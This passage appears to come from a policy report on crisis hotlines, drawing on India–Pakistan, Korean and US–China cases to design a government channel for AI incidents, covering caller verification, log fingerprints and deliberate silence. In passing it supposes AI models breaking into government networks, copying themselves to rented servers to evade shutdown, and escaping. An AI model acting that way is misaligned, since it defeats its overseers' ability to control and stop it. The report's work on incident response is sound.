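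India's own officials made the denial less convincing. US Embassy New Delhi's *Mumbai Terror Attacks* (2008), a diplomatic cable, records that on 1 December a senior Indian foreign ministry official told American diplomats the call had taken place, then corrected herself two days later. The embassy suspected that talking points drafted in case Zardari telephoned had misled her.

A prisoner with a mobile phone fooled the Pakistani president with a hoax call, and the Indian and Pakistani governments each treated the result as a manoeuvre by the other. Mukherjee (2008), in *Statement by External Affairs Minister, Mr. Pranab Mukherjee on the hoax telephone call*, accused people in Pakistan of using the episode to divert attention from where the Mumbai attack had been planned.

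### Haider's paradox

Diplomats class hotlines as confidence-building measures, which are meant to reassure a rival. Ejaz Haider, a Pakistani journalist, argues in his chapter of *Crisis Communications* that such measures "work the least when you need them most". The editors explain this with a term from the political scientist Ole Holsti, the "inherent bad faith model". Someone who holds this model assumes that the adversary is hostile and interprets even a friendly gesture as a trick. A crisis strengthens that assumption, so an honest message is less likely to be believed when it is most needed.

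The record contains at least one exception. Yusuf and Zeb report that India and Pakistan still exchanged their annual lists of nuclear facilities on 1 January 2002, while India was mobilising for a possible war and the DGMO line was out of use. The exchange had a fixed date, and neither side had to believe anything about the other's plans that month. Haider's paradox applies most strongly to messages about current intentions, which are the kind an AI incident channel would carry.

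One partial reply to Haider is that even a dishonest counterpart reveals something, as Indian officers found at Kargil when the Pakistanis on the line changed their tone. However, officials learn most from a false message when they already know the truth. India had soldiers facing the intruders and weeks to compare the calls with events on the ground. A government whose hospitals were failing because of a foreign AI model might have only an hour, and very few facts of its own to check the message against.

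*Crisis Prevention and Management in South Asia* (Cervasio, Wheeler and McClafferty, 2024) proposes another response, a trusted line between the two countries' leaders to help them tell credible signals from noise. But the prime ministers already have a hotline, and a new one would not give them a reason to believe each other.

Indian and Pakistani experts told Cervasio and colleagues that each country was confident the other would show restraint in a crisis. A government that already has this confidence is more likely to believe an innocent explanation given over a hotline.

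### How much a message can change

A worked example shows why an honest message can have so little effect. The numbers are illustrative because nobody has counted attacks disguised as accidents.

Suppose an AI system from one country damages networks in another, and the victim's government thinks accident and attack equally likely. Suppose the other government would claim it was an accident in 90 percent of accidents and 60 percent of attacks. Out of 100 accidents and 100 attacks, the victim would hear that claim 150 times, and it would be true 90 times. Hearing it therefore raises the probability of an accident from 50 percent to only 60 percent.

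Now suppose the message comes with evidence that an honest government could send in 90 percent of accidents, but an attacker could supply in only 10 percent of attacks. Across 100 accidents and 100 attacks, the victim would receive 100 such messages, 90 of them true, so the probability of an accident rises to 90 percent.

| What the victim's government receives | How often in accidents | How often in attacks | Probability of accident, if 50% before | Probability of accident, if 10% before |
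|---|---|---|---|---|
| The word "accident" alone | 90% | 60% | 60% | 14% |
| No claim of an accident | 10% | 40% | 20% | 3% |
| "Accident" with evidence that is hard to fake | 90% | 10% | 90% | 50% |

The last column quantifies Haider's paradox. In a crisis, the victim might initially put the chance of an accident at only 10 percent, and the same honest statement would raise it to just 14 percent. Attackers would probably also lie more often, because delaying retaliation is worth more in a crisis. If they said "accident" 90 percent of the time, as honest governments do, the victim would learn nothing from the statement.

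The middle row shows why a government should still send the bare message. If it stayed silent, the other side's estimate of the probability that the incident was an accident would fall from 50 percent to 20 percent. A victim can sometimes recognize an accident without being told, as Pakistan apparently did with the BrahMos missile, which was unarmed and did little damage. An intrusion into a computer network seldom leaves evidence that is so easy to interpret.

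Demanding evidence too early can also make honest reports less believable. Suppose an honest government could find evidence within the first hour for only half the accidents it reported. Out of 100 accidents, 45 would produce a message with evidence and 45 a message without. Out of 100 attacks, 10 would produce a message with evidence and 50 a message without. After a first message without evidence, the probability of an accident would be 47 percent, slightly lower than before the message arrived. The operating rules of an AI incident channel should therefore specify when evidence is due, so that nobody holds its absence from the first message against the sender.

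### Proving who is calling

The 2008 call came over an ordinary telephone. A dedicated line removes much of the risk of an imposter, but officials in a hurry will use whatever phone is nearest, and intruders can get into dedicated equipment too. An AI incident channel needs its own identity check, which officials should complete before discussing anything else.

The oldest method of verifying a caller is to hang up and call back. Under the procedure Dawn described, Zardari's staff should have called back on "the given number". That would have exposed a caller who had faked the ministry's number on the caller ID, because the ministry would have answered, but not a caller who gave his own number. The two desks should therefore call back only on numbers they exchanged in advance.

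Digital signatures give stronger evidence of who sent a message. Each desk signs its messages with a secret key, and the other desk uses a matching public key to check who signed and whether anyone has altered the text. But someone could steal a key, and the incident itself might involve a model that has broken into government computers. Each desk should keep its key on a device with no network connection, and both need a procedure for cancelling a stolen key.

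The first notification should be in writing. A written message gives translators time and leaves a record. It also conveys no tone of voice, and tone seems to have mattered in 2008, when the army chief reportedly told associates that the caller's threatening manner had bewildered him. A conversation is better for questions and answers, and can follow once a signed message has established who is on the line.

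Officials should not rely on recognising a caller's voice. Indian officials told the US embassy that Mukherjee had never spoken to Zardari by phone, so Zardari may have had little to compare the caller's voice with. Software can now imitate a person from a short recording, and there are hours of recorded speeches by ministers. Even two officials who talked every week could be fooled, so they should exchange a code on each call.

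Pakistan had a verification procedure in 2008, but its staff bypassed it because the situation was tense. Late at night, staff are tempted to take shortcuts if a check involves a ministry and an embassy. A one-minute check is easier to enforce, and the rules should not let anyone, including a leader's own staff, waive it.

Strict checks could also block a genuine warning, for instance if an officer used an expired code. The receiving desk should treat a message that fails these checks as unconfirmed and contact the other desk on a known line. Meanwhile, it can take precautions that would do little harm if the message were false, such as saving network records that would otherwise be overwritten.

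The same tools would help with denials. Within minutes of learning about the hoax, India could have sent a signed message stating that no minister had called. Pakistan would have known that the denial was official and would have had to judge only whether it was true.

### Proving what happened

A message can be authentic and still fail to persuade. Pakistan knew that the message it rejected in May 2025 came from India. To show that an AI incident was an accident, a government has to offer something that would be hard for an attacker to provide or would harm the attacker's interests.

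During the Mumbai crisis, an unknown group calling itself the Deccan Mujahideen claimed responsibility by email, which pointed towards culprits inside India. According to Nayak and Krepon, within four days an Indian reporter had published forensic evidence from Indian intelligence that the email had been written on a computer in Pakistan. This evidence exposed the claim as a decoy, but it could not show whether Pakistani officials had known of the attack, which was the question most likely to decide whether India retaliated. Technical evidence about an AI model would have the same limit, because it can show what the model did without showing what a government intended.

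The most useful evidence in the first hours would be technical indicators, such as the network addresses the model uses and the digital fingerprints of its files. Accurate indicators let the victim block the model, so an attacker that supplied them would help defeat its own attack. An attacker might still give up one route to protect another, so the victim should check whether the indicators account for all the damage it can see.

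System logs, the records of what a model did and which accounts gave it instructions, can explain more. But the sender holds the logs and can edit them, so they are weak evidence unless the other side can detect changes.

A visible shutdown is weak evidence of the sender's intent. The sender would announce that it was cutting off certain servers at a stated minute, and the victim would watch whether the hostile traffic stopped. A successful shutdown would end the harm, but a deliberate attacker could stop the traffic too. An honest sender's shutdown might also fail if the model had copied itself to rented servers elsewhere. The traffic would continue, and the sender would appear to have broken its word, as Gandhi did over Brasstacks. The message should name the machines that will go offline and warn that copies may be running on others.

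### Sharing evidence without giving away secrets

A full log might expose the model's capabilities and unfixed security flaws, which rival governments would hesitate to share even in routine exchanges. It might also show whose data the model handled and how the developer caught the model. An honest government therefore has good reasons to withhold evidence, and the other side can't tell its caution from guilt.

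Limited disclosure would reduce this conflict. The sender could begin with indicators, which help the victim most and reveal comparatively little about how the developer built the model. Within the first hours, it could then send a short fingerprint of its whole log, made with a standard cryptographic method. The fingerprint need not reveal what the log contains, but any later change to an entry would produce a different fingerprint. The sender could afterwards release a few entries, and the other desk could confirm that they came from the original log.

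The method can't prove that the entries were true when the system recorded them, and a government that planned an attack could prepare a false log beforehand. The sender would also tend to release the entries that suited it. To counter this, the victim could choose the entries itself, by listing times when its own equipment recorded the model's traffic and asking for the log entries that match. If the sender had falsified a fifth of the entries the victim could check this way, and comparison with the victim's records would expose any false one, ten randomly chosen requests would have about an 89 percent chance of catching at least one (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

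Requests should be as narrow as the question allows. The Hindu's *MEA added to confusion over 2008 hoax call to Zardari* reports that on 29 November 2008 India's foreign secretary, Shivshankar Menon, asked the Americans whether they had traced the hoax calls received by the State Department. He requested only the phone numbers of calls made from India. Those numbers would have told him little about how the Americans screened their calls, and Indian investigators could have looked them up in their own telephone records.

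## Refusing to answer as a means of pressure

Even a signed and verified message achieves little if the other government has stopped answering. Deliberate silence is when a government refuses to answer a working line or cuts it. North Korea has done this at least ten times since 1976, so the Korean lines provide plenty of evidence about why governments choose silence and what might discourage it.

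### Ten silences on the Korean lines

Moon and Boo give the grievance behind each of seven cuts up to 2020. They leave out an eighth, which began in 1996 after a North Korean submarine on an infiltration mission ran aground in the South. *The hotlines between North and South Korea* (2018), a history on the website Electrospaces, includes it and supplies most of the dates up to 2018. The history probably misdates one reopening. It gives 29 September 1980, five days after the North cut the line, as the date the North reopened it to discuss flood aid. Keesing's Record of World Events' *North-South relations* (1985) dates the North's gift of flood relief to September 1984, so the line was probably closed for four years.

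The dates below are for the civilian line at Panmunjom. Military lines sometimes closed or reopened on other days.

| Silent from | Until | Length | Grievance or trigger | What came with the reopening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 August 1976 | 7 February 1980 | 3 years 5 months | Military alert after North Korean soldiers killed two US officers with axes at Panmunjom | Agreement to discuss talks between prime ministers |
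| 24 September 1980 | 29 September 1984 | 4 years | Failure of the preparatory meetings for those talks, largely over US troops in the South | North Korean flood aid to the South |
| November 1996 | 14 August 2000 | 3 years 9 months | Grounding of the North Korean submarine | First ministerial talks |
| November 2008 | 25 August 2009 | 9 months | South Korea's co-sponsorship of a UN resolution on human rights in the North | Red Cross talks |
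| 26 May 2010 | 12 January 2011 | 7½ months | South Korean sanctions over the sinking of the Cheonan | Three North Korean proposals for talks |
| 11 March 2013 | 7 June 2013 | 3 months | UN sanctions after a nuclear test; US–South Korean exercises | A military line for cross-border travel followed in September |
| February 2016 | 3 January 2018 | 23 months | South Korea's closure of the Kaesong Industrial Complex, a joint factory zone in the North | Senior-level talks six days later |
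| 9 June 2020 | 27 July 2021 | 413 days | Propaganda leaflets from the South | Letters between the two leaders |
| 10 August 2021 | 4 October 2021 | 55 days | US–South Korean exercises | Kim Jong Un's public offer to reopen the lines |
| 7 April 2023 | No reopening by 5 December 2026 | 1,338 days so far | None given | |

These grievances had nothing to do with how the lines worked or what anyone had said on them. The cut of June 2020, for example, began with leaflets that defectors in the South were sending across the border. Moon and Boo think Seoul's failure to carry out the 2018 summit agreements and the North's worsening relations with Washington also contributed. The Asia Business Daily reported that South Korean officials rang at noon on 9 June, when the cut was due to take effect, and got no answer.

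The two leaders began exchanging letters in April 2021 and agreed to reopen the lines as a first step. DW's *North, South Korea restore emergency hotline* (2021) quotes the North's state news agency calling this "a big stride in recovering the mutual trust". The North stopped answering again two weeks later, when the United States and South Korea began preliminary exercises.

Seoul had a precedent for expecting a short interruption. In March 2009 the North cut its military lines over a joint exercise and restored them the day after it ended, as Yang recalls in *Severed Inter-Korean Communication Line... Possibility of Reconnection*. This time the North was still not answering on 27 August, the day after the exercises ended, according to Yoo in *North Korea Unresponsive to South Korea's Regular Call Attempts*. It did not start answering again until 4 October.

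In April 2023 North Korea stopped answering the inter-Korean hotlines without giving a reason. Asia Economy's *North Korea Unreachable for Four Days... Government Weighs Unilateral Communication Blockade* reports that on the fourth day officials in Seoul were only leaning towards the view that the silence was deliberate. They suspected anger over joint exercises and a South Korean report on human rights in the North. On the fifth day the unification minister, Kwon Young-se, called the silence "unilateral and irresponsible", according to The Korea Times (2023).

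### From April 2023 to December 2026

That silence has almost certainly continued. President Lee Jae Myung said on 19 June 2026 that the emergency hotlines and all other channels were cut (Xinhua, *S. Korea says all communication channels with DPRK cut off*, 2026). The South's defence ministry said on 22 October that the military hotlines were cut (Xinhua, *S. Korea urges DPRK to return to dialogue*, 2026). On 5 November the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, was still urging the two sides to resume contact. Neither government has announced a reopening since. In a written message on 4 December, Lee promised not to miss even a small opening with the North (Cho, *Lee: doing the utmost to revive the embers of peace*, 2026, in Korean).

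From 9 June 2020 to 5 December 2026, the lines were out of use for 413 + 55 + 1,338 = 1,806 of 2,370 days, or 76 percent. If the two sides had quietly reconnected them the day after Guterres's appeal, the figure would still be 75 percent. The dates in the table give about 30 percent for September 1971 to June 2020. If nothing changes, the current interruption will become the longest in April 2027.

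Lee has made several offers since taking office in June 2025. Both sides stopped their propaganda loudspeakers at the border that month, according to The Korea Times' *S. Korea urges NK to stop border escalation acts* (2026). In April 2026 his unification minister, Chung Dong-young, asked the European Union to mediate, according to DW's *South Korea turns to EU to revive talks with the North* (2026). The Korea Times' *Lee proposes talks with NK to formally end Korean War* (2026) reports that on 15 August Lee proposed talks on formally ending the war and halting the North's nuclear programme.

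The most specific offer came on 23 October, when the defence ministry proposed military talks to confirm where the border runs, prevent accidental clashes and restore the military line (Ok, 2026, *Defence ministry formally proposes inter-Korean military talks*). A week later the North fired ballistic missiles (Euronews, 2026, *North Korea fires missiles as South seeks border talks*). *Getting through the needle's eye of inter-Korean relations* (Park Soo-chan, 2026) quotes a June post in which Chung had already written that Pyongyang had responded only with a heavy, cold silence.

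This silence may be different from the earlier ones. In December 2023 Kim Jong Un declared inter-Korean dialogue over and called the South the "main enemy", according to *Lee Jae-myung's Inter-Korean Policy*, from the Polish Institute of International Affairs. A government that uses silence to bargain eventually says what it wants in return. North Korea has instead ignored offers that it might once have welcomed, which suggests that it no longer wants any relationship with the South. If so, remedies that make silence a poor bargaining tool would not get it to answer the phone again.

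### Why silence is attractive

North Korea needs no troops or equipment to leave a phone unanswered, and it can reverse the decision in a moment. On 3 January 2018, after almost two years of silence, Kim Jong Un ordered the Panmunjom line to reopen that afternoon. His officials rang at exactly the appointed time, and the two sides spent 20 minutes checking the connection. In June 2020, the North chose a more violent gesture that was much harder to reverse, blowing up the joint liaison office at Kaesong.

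Silence is also easy to notice. DW's *North cuts hotline over drills* describes how the North missed two calls one Monday in March 2013 and South Korean officials told reporters the same day. The routine calls that help staff find a fault therefore also give a government a fixed time to show displeasure by not answering.

Refusing to answer appeals to a government mainly because it can later offer to restore the line as a concession. A South Korean Unification Ministry official said in June 2020 that the North had usually both cut the lines and proposed restoring them. In January 2011, the North reopened the Panmunjom line on the day it proposed talks about cross-border tours and Kaesong, according to VietnamPlus' *RoK, DPRK restore border communication*. When it answered again in October 2021, a South Korean official told his counterpart that Seoul was "very pleased", though Seoul had only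 regained the contact it had before that August. Axios' *North, South Korea reopen hotlines in attempt to mend relationship* quotes the Associated Press on the North's habit of using the hotlines as a bargaining chip.

It is harder to show what the North has gained in return. The 2021 exercises ran to their scheduled end despite the silence. NK News' *A hotline history* argues that Pyongyang has controlled the pace of events on the peninsula by choosing when to answer. That control has some value, but it is not the same as getting the other side to change its policy.

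### Danger as leverage

When a government stops answering a hotline, an accident is more likely to turn into a clash, and the government can use that danger as pressure. The side that fears a clash more will make greater concessions to restore the line.

Suppose, for illustration, that silence raises the chance of a deadly clash from 1 percent a month to 3 percent. If a clash would do 100 units of harm to the South and 40 to the North, each month of silence adds 2 units of expected harm for the South and 0.8 for the North. The South would concede up to 2 units a month to end the silence, and the North comes out ahead if it gets more than 0.8. If a clash would do 100 units of harm to each, the North would need at least 2 units to cover its own risk. The South would concede no more than that, so the North would gain nothing from silence.

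These harms depend on what each government believes, so a government can gain by seeming not to care about an accident. It may also misjudge the danger. North Korea's refusal to answer has left the two sides few ways to settle small incidents on the border. The Korea Times' *UN chief calls for restoration of inter-Korean communication channels amid DMZ tensions* (2026) reports that a mine explosion injured three South Korean soldiers on 21 September 2026. South Korea and the UN Command concluded that the North had deliberately planted the mines on the southern side of the border. The North denied this. North Korean troops then crossed the border about 40 times in October and November, according to a lawmaker quoted in The Korea Times' *North Korean troops cross inter-Korean border about 40 times* (2026).

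In October Kim Yo Jong, the North Korean leader's sister, complained that the South had used loudspeaker warnings and shots in at least two places, and threatened to start loudspeaker broadcasts in response. The South might have given its warnings less provocatively by phone.

Moon and Boo argue that a working military line could have prevented the death of a South Korean fisheries official in September 2020. He disappeared from his ship and ended up in North Korean waters, where a North Korean crew shot him dead, citing coronavirus quarantine. The line would have given the South a way to ask for him back, but a call would have saved him only if the South had known where he was in time and the North had been willing to make an exception to its quarantine.

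### China's unanswered calls

American officials have similar complaints about China. After American aircraft accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, Jiang Zemin refused to take Bill Clinton's call for several days. After an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided in 2001, China's foreign ministry took 12 hours to answer a call from the US ambassador, Joseph Prueher. *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) reviews these cases and the reasons Chinese experts have given.

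Elmgren and Koh count the 2001 case as an unanswered call on the leaders' hotline. Freeman and McFarland, however, describe an ambassador telephoning a ministry that eventually answered. If their account is right, the case is weaker evidence of how Beijing treats hotlines.

When Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022, neither US defence secretary Lloyd Austin nor General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, could reach his Chinese counterpart. Austin tried the Defense Telephone Link in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, and China refused the call. The Americans had understood that the link existed for such events. China's defence ministry said Washington had "not created the proper atmosphere" for an exchange.

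Freeman and McFarland give several reasons for this conduct. Chinese leaders object to American military operations near their coast and see rules for managing close encounters as a way of legitimising them. On this view, a hotline makes dangerous operations feel safer, as a seat belt does for a driver who speeds. North Korea's objection to joint exercises is comparable, since a working line makes those exercises safer to hold. Chinese strategists have also described crises as chances to show resolve and gain negotiating leverage. Beijing prefers to address what it calls the root cause of instability, which it sees as Washington's refusal to respect China's political system and core interests.

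Hu Bo of Peking University adds that the Soviet Union was America's military equal and China is not, so China cannot risk the same openness. Wu Riqiang of Tsinghua University argues that Beijing considers it more important to build its retaliatory forces and keep them secret than to offer reassurance. Both explanations would apply to a weaker party in any rivalry, even one acting in good faith.

The seat-belt argument assumes that American forces behave more cautiously when China does not answer, but Freeman and McFarland give no case in which they did. An unanswered call might instead leave both militaries running the same risks with less information.

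Some of the delays may also have been unrelated to pressure. Junior Chinese officials have little authority to speak for the government, and one who talked to Americans without approval could be accused of being under foreign influence. Officials therefore wait until the top leadership has agreed on a response, which can take days. This could explain the 12-hour delay in 2001 and perhaps the delay of several days in 1999. It does not explain the refusal in 2023, for which the ministry gave a political reason.

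China answered when it was worried. In the autumn of 2020, it feared that Donald Trump might start a military crisis before the presidential election, and Milley used the defence link to assure his counterpart that this would not happen. This fits the argument about fear, because China wanted the information more than it wanted to show displeasure.

China also tends to negotiate new channels after a crisis has passed. Talks on the leaders' link followed the Taiwan Strait confrontation of 1996, for example, and in 2014 the two militaries signed two memoranda on avoiding crises a few months after hacking charges damaged relations. Freeman and McFarland warn against treating this willingness to negotiate as a promise to answer. The same caution applies to the AI agreement of September 2026.

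### Testing the remedies against the Korean record

Five remedies could make an AI incident channel less vulnerable to one side refusing to answer. The table shows how well each would have worked in the announced cut of June 2020 and the unexplained silence that began in April 2023.

| Remedy | June 2020 | April 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the line apart from other disputes | Would have failed for a general-purpose line | Would probably have failed |
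| One-way notices that need no reply | Would have worked only over a route the North did not control | Might have worked if the North left its equipment on |
| Automatic acknowledgement | Would have failed once the North disconnected the line | Might have worked, for the same reason |
| An agreed meaning for a missed call | Would have worked, but added little to the North's own announcement | Would have worked, and saved several days of doubt |
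| A ban on suspension | Would have failed | Would have failed |

Keeping an AI channel separate from other disputes is good practice but offers limited protection. In Korea, separation helped lines with a narrow purpose. The maritime channels kept working in March 2009 while the military lines were down, and in 2010 the air traffic line came back almost three months before the Red Cross line. A general-purpose line lacked this protection because the North used it to protest about any issue.

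The US–China working group on cybersecurity is a closer precedent for AI because its subject was technical and the dispute that interrupted it was about that subject. China suspended its participation in 2014 after the United States indicted Chinese hackers with alleged ties to the Chinese military. If Washington accused a Chinese company of stealing an American model, Beijing could similarly retaliate by closing an AI channel, even if the accusation was made through another channel.

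One-way notices are more promising, because the sender does not need the other side's consent. The usual procedure at Panmunjom still requires someone to pick up the phone, because a liaison officer reads the document aloud. The fax machine beside the phones could receive a message without anyone answering, if the North left it connected. Since the lines went dead, Seoul has relied on public statements, and it made the October offer of military talks at a press briefing. Making that offer public did no harm, but a notice describing an unfixed flaw in an AI model could not be announced publicly.

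A rule that notices require no reply would also suit the Chinese system, because an official could pass a notice to engineers without waiting for the leadership to decide whether to talk. But one-way notices fail when the silent government is the one with the information. If a Chinese model were damaging American networks and Beijing refused to talk, sending notices would not help Washington learn anything about the model.

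Automatic acknowledgement would at least confirm that a message had arrived. Freeman and McFarland credit the risk expert Christian Ruhl with proposing a text-based hotline with this feature, which would let a junior official confirm receipt without committing the government to anything. If a machine sent the receipt, nobody would have to decide whether to send it. But an acknowledgement does not guarantee an answer. In 2016 a Chinese ship that had seized an American underwater drone acknowledged the US Navy's radio messages and then ignored them.

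North Korea could have stopped automatic receipts by switching off the machine, and presumably would have done so in June 2020, when it promised to cut every line. In April 2023 it may only have told its staff not to pick up. If so, the machine would have kept sending receipts, and Seoul would have known on the first day that the line still worked. Desks would have to label these receipts clearly, because a sender could mistake one for evidence that a person had read the warning.

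An agreed meaning for a missed call is the most durable of the five, because either side can apply it alone. For instance, the two desks might agree that after two missed calls in a row, each will treat the line as out of service and switch to another route. Under that rule, Seoul would have treated the military lines as out of service on the afternoon of 7 April 2023, but its officials were still weighing the possibilities on 10 April.

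The agreed rules should define a missed call as a line out of service rather than a protest. The caller would then follow the same procedure for a flood, a power cut or a political order, and would not need to announce a snub. Defining a missed call as a protest would give governments a convenient way to make one. The rule also requires the caller to keep calling. The Asia Business Daily reported in June 2020 that the Unification Ministry had stopped its daily attempts until the two sides agreed to resume, while Reuters reported that South Korea kept trying every day at 9 a.m. and 4 p.m. Those are the times of the military calls, so the army may have continued after the ministry stopped.

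The Korean record suggests that a ban on suspending hotlines would do little to prevent it. The two Koreas' Basic Agreement, in force since 1992, committed both sides to set up and operate direct telephone lines between their militaries to prevent unintended clashes. The North has cut or ignored lines eight times since then. A notice period would have been just as easy to disregard, since in June 2020 the North announced its cut on the day it took effect. A ban could still make a suspension more embarrassing for a government that cares about its reputation for keeping agreements, and China probably cares more than North Korea does. But China could comply with the text by leaving the line connected and not answering it.

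Governments could also reduce what a side gains by not answering if they agreed in advance that either side may resume contact at any time, without talks or a joint announcement. In July 2021, the leaders' letters and public statements turned a telephone connection into a diplomatic achievement, which the North could take away two weeks later. Resuming contact without an announcement would be difficult for a government that wanted to show its voters that relations were improving.

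### Whether the danger of AI would keep both sides talking

Elmgren and Koh expect Washington to worry that China will demand concessions for taking part in an AI channel. They think the strongest safeguard is for both governments to see the danger as roughly equal, since neither would want to use the channel as leverage. They already see signs of this. China's 2025 emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. In the United States, Anthropic's limited release of its Mythos model appears to have pushed the Trump administration towards closer oversight of advanced models.

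Greater danger does not by itself make silence less worthwhile for the side using it. In the earlier example, the South lost 2 units from a month of silence and the North lost 0.8. If the possible damage were ten times as great for both, they would lose 20 and 8. The silent side would run ten times the risk, but the gap between the two losses, which is its room for a profitable deal, would also grow tenfold, from 1.2 units to 12. Its leverage shrinks only when the two sides' fears become more equal, and a government can hide how afraid it is.

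Timing may matter more. On an ordinary day a serious AI incident is unlikely, so neither side risks much by staying silent. During an incident silence becomes much more dangerous, and North Korea and China have communicated when they feared escalation. The North sent its message of regret immediately after the naval clash of 2002, and China took Milley's call in 2020. A government might cut an AI channel over a trade dispute in March, then want it back within the hour when a model escaped in June. The equipment might well work, as it did at Panmunjom in 2018, but the staff would have gone three months without practice, and the other side would have reason to doubt a sudden call.

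The American and Chinese governments would rarely need an AI incident hotline equally. The country suffering the damage would want information urgently, while the country the model came from would hold most of it and might be in no danger. If an American model caused damage in China, Washington would have more to gain from silence. It might refuse to answer to protect a company's secrets or to press Beijing in an unrelated dispute.

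## Other routes when the main line is dead

An agreed rule for giving up on a dead or unanswered line is useful only if there is a fallback route, meaning another way to deliver the message. In Korea, the best-documented fallback route is the UN Command line. India and Pakistan have relied mostly on other governments, especially the United States.

### The pink phone at Panmunjom

UN Command duty officers staff the pink phone at all hours from a building about 12 metres from North Korea. The other phone is in Panmungak, a building on the northern side. Yang's *UN Command Maintains 24-Hour Hotline with North Korea* reports that the two sides had exchanged 130 notifications by 2019 and that they test the line twice a day, though Moon and Boo counted one daily test. Talking Points Memo, drawing on the Wall Street Journal, puts the two tests at 9:30 a.m. and 3:30 p.m. One American officer, Lieutenant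 Commander Daniel McShane, spoke with his North Korean counterparts often enough to chat about their love lives and the Los Angeles Dodgers.

North Korea stopped answering the hotline in March 2013, on McShane's first day in the job, according to Ham in *Korea's Uneasy Truce Keeps U.S. Troops Alert at DMZ*. The hotline was restored in July 2018, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Pink North Korea Direct Hotline Released by UN Command*. The civilian liaison line was also silent for about 26 months of that period.

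The UN Command still got some messages to North Korea. It twice proposed talks between generals after three mines seriously wounded two South Korean sergeants in August 2015, according to *U.N. Command proposes general officer-level talks with N. Korea*. The phone was dead, so it must have used another method. A spokesman said the North had neither accepted nor refused the talks.

Since June 2020 the inter-Korean lines have been dead most of the time, but the UN Command line has apparently stayed open. A fallback route is valuable only if it works when the main line doesn't, and the UN Command line has done that in some years but not in others.

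### What the line has carried since April 2023

In July 2023 an American soldier, Private Travis King, ran across the border at Panmunjom. A news-agency guide to the possible channels, reposted by the magazine Coffee or Die, described the pink phone as one of the most reliable ways to reach North Korea and also listed Swedish diplomats. American officials said they had tried to contact the North but had no answer yet.

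Evidence supports reports that North Korea used the line in October 2024 to give notice of border works. State media announced on 9 October that the North would seal its southern border. The army's General Staff said it had messaged US forces at 9:45 a.m. to prevent misjudgement and accidental conflict. The Korea Daily's *North Korea shuts down border, severs ties with South Korea* reports that the UN Command confirmed receiving the message by hotline but withheld the details to protect the channel. South Korea's defence ministry checked the message with the UN Command, according to ABC News' *North Korea vows to block border with South Korea*.

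The North gave another notice on 25 June 2025, and Seoul confirmed it five days later, as The Asia Business Daily's *North Korea Notifies UNC of "Border Fortification Work"* reports. The table lists the known messages. In the table, "border" means the Military Demarcation Line, which runs through the middle of the Demilitarized Zone (DMZ).

| Date | Sender | Message | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | North Korea | It would cut road and rail links and fortify the border | UN Command and Seoul confirmed receipt |
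| June 2025 | North Korea | It would resume building fences and barriers in the DMZ | Seoul confirmed the notice |
| November 2025 | South Korea, through the UN Command | Offer of talks on where the border runs | UN Command denied passing it on |
| Before late June 2026 | UN Command | Warnings about troops close to the border | Troops moved north, according to the UN Command |
| 21 September 2026 | UN Command | Contact as a helicopter was to enter the DMZ for wounded soldiers | North Korea reportedly answered at once |
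| Soon after 30 September 2026 | UN Command | Finding that North Korean mines broke the armistice | North Korean officers reportedly listened and hung up |

The evidence that Seoul can send its own messages this way is weak. On 17 November 2025 a defence ministry official publicly offered the North talks on the border, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Military Proposes Talks with North Korea*. The ministry said it had also expressed its wish for talks through the UN Command. The UN Command denied conveying this, as Yang reports in *UNC and Defense Ministry in Continued Dispute*. Both statements could be true if the UN Command received the message but did not pass it on. In that case Seoul might have mistaken an undelivered offer for a rejected one. An intermediary on an AI incident route should therefore confirm both when it receives a message and when it passes it on.

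The September 2026 call followed the mine explosion that injured three South Korean soldiers. Yun (2026), in the Herald Business's *North Korea answered the UN Command's "pink phone" on the day of the mine blast*, says the North is known to answer only at the two daily tests. If the tests are still at the times Talking Points Memo gave, a caller at a random moment would wait an average of 7.5 hours for the next one, and at most 18. This time the North picked up immediately. Chun Ha-ram, the politician whose office disclosed the call, took the quick answer as evidence that the North was nervously watching mines it had laid. But a duty officer who knew of a nearby explosion might have answered just as fast for other reasons.

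The later notice achieved less. The UN Command had already published its finding on 30 September, and Kim Yo Jong had dismissed the South's case that morning as a "self-staged farce", according to Bahk (2026), in *UNC confirms armistice violation as military demands NK apology*. The duty officer's listeners could hardly contradict her when he read out the finding. Seoul took its demand for an apology to the UN Security Council in a letter dated 22 October, The Korea Times reports. The letter put the complaint on record, but it came a month after the event, too late to serve as a warning.

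The UN Command is hardly a neutral go-between. Although it has 18 member countries, its commander, General Xavier Brunson, also heads the US forces in South Korea. Yi (2026), in *UNC's future plan on NK mine blast issue under wraps*, notes that it takes direction from the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, not the UN secretary-general. North Korea probably answers because of this American connection, since it wants to avoid an accidental clash with US troops and can talk to American officers while ignoring Seoul.

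The two allies also contradict each other. In June 2026 Seoul called North Korean fences 80 metres from the border a clear violation of the armistice. The UN Command replied in a public fact sheet that fences north of the border were allowed and that it applied the same standard to both sides (Bahk 2026, *UNC, S. Korean gov't clash over NK's border activity*). Its reply may make the UN Command more acceptable to Pyongyang, but the disagreement also lets North Korea choose whichever of the two positions it prefers.

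### The intelligence link

The line between the two Korean intelligence agencies reportedly stayed open when the North cut the others in June 2020. But Moon and Boo name the UN Command line as the only exception. They include the intelligence lines in their count of inter-Korean links, so the accounts conflict. Moon had recently advised the South Korean president and might have preferred not to reveal that a secret line still worked.

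Some route was certainly working by April 2021, when the two leaders began exchanging letters while the liaison and military lines were still dead. The intelligence agencies most likely carried the letters, though neither government has said so. It is not known whether the agencies still talk. According to Xinhua, President Lee told reporters in June 2026 that all channels were cut and that small clashes still occurred, but he might have said the same even if a secret line were open.

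A secret link like this is a reasonable last resort for leaders, but it is poorly suited to the first hour of an AI incident, because the engineers and duty officers who have the facts may not know it exists.

### Washington as South Asia's go-between

Pakistan appealed to Washington after the hoax call of 2008, and in May 2025 American officials called New Delhi while the Indian and Pakistani prime ministers did not speak to each other. Akhtar argues that India and Pakistan have "increasingly relied on third parties" instead of their own lines. But neither country has a formal arrangement with the United States for passing messages in a crisis. She also says these gaps contributed to the accidental BrahMos launch, which is a stretch, because the missile's connectors had been left plugged in and better communications would not have prevented that.

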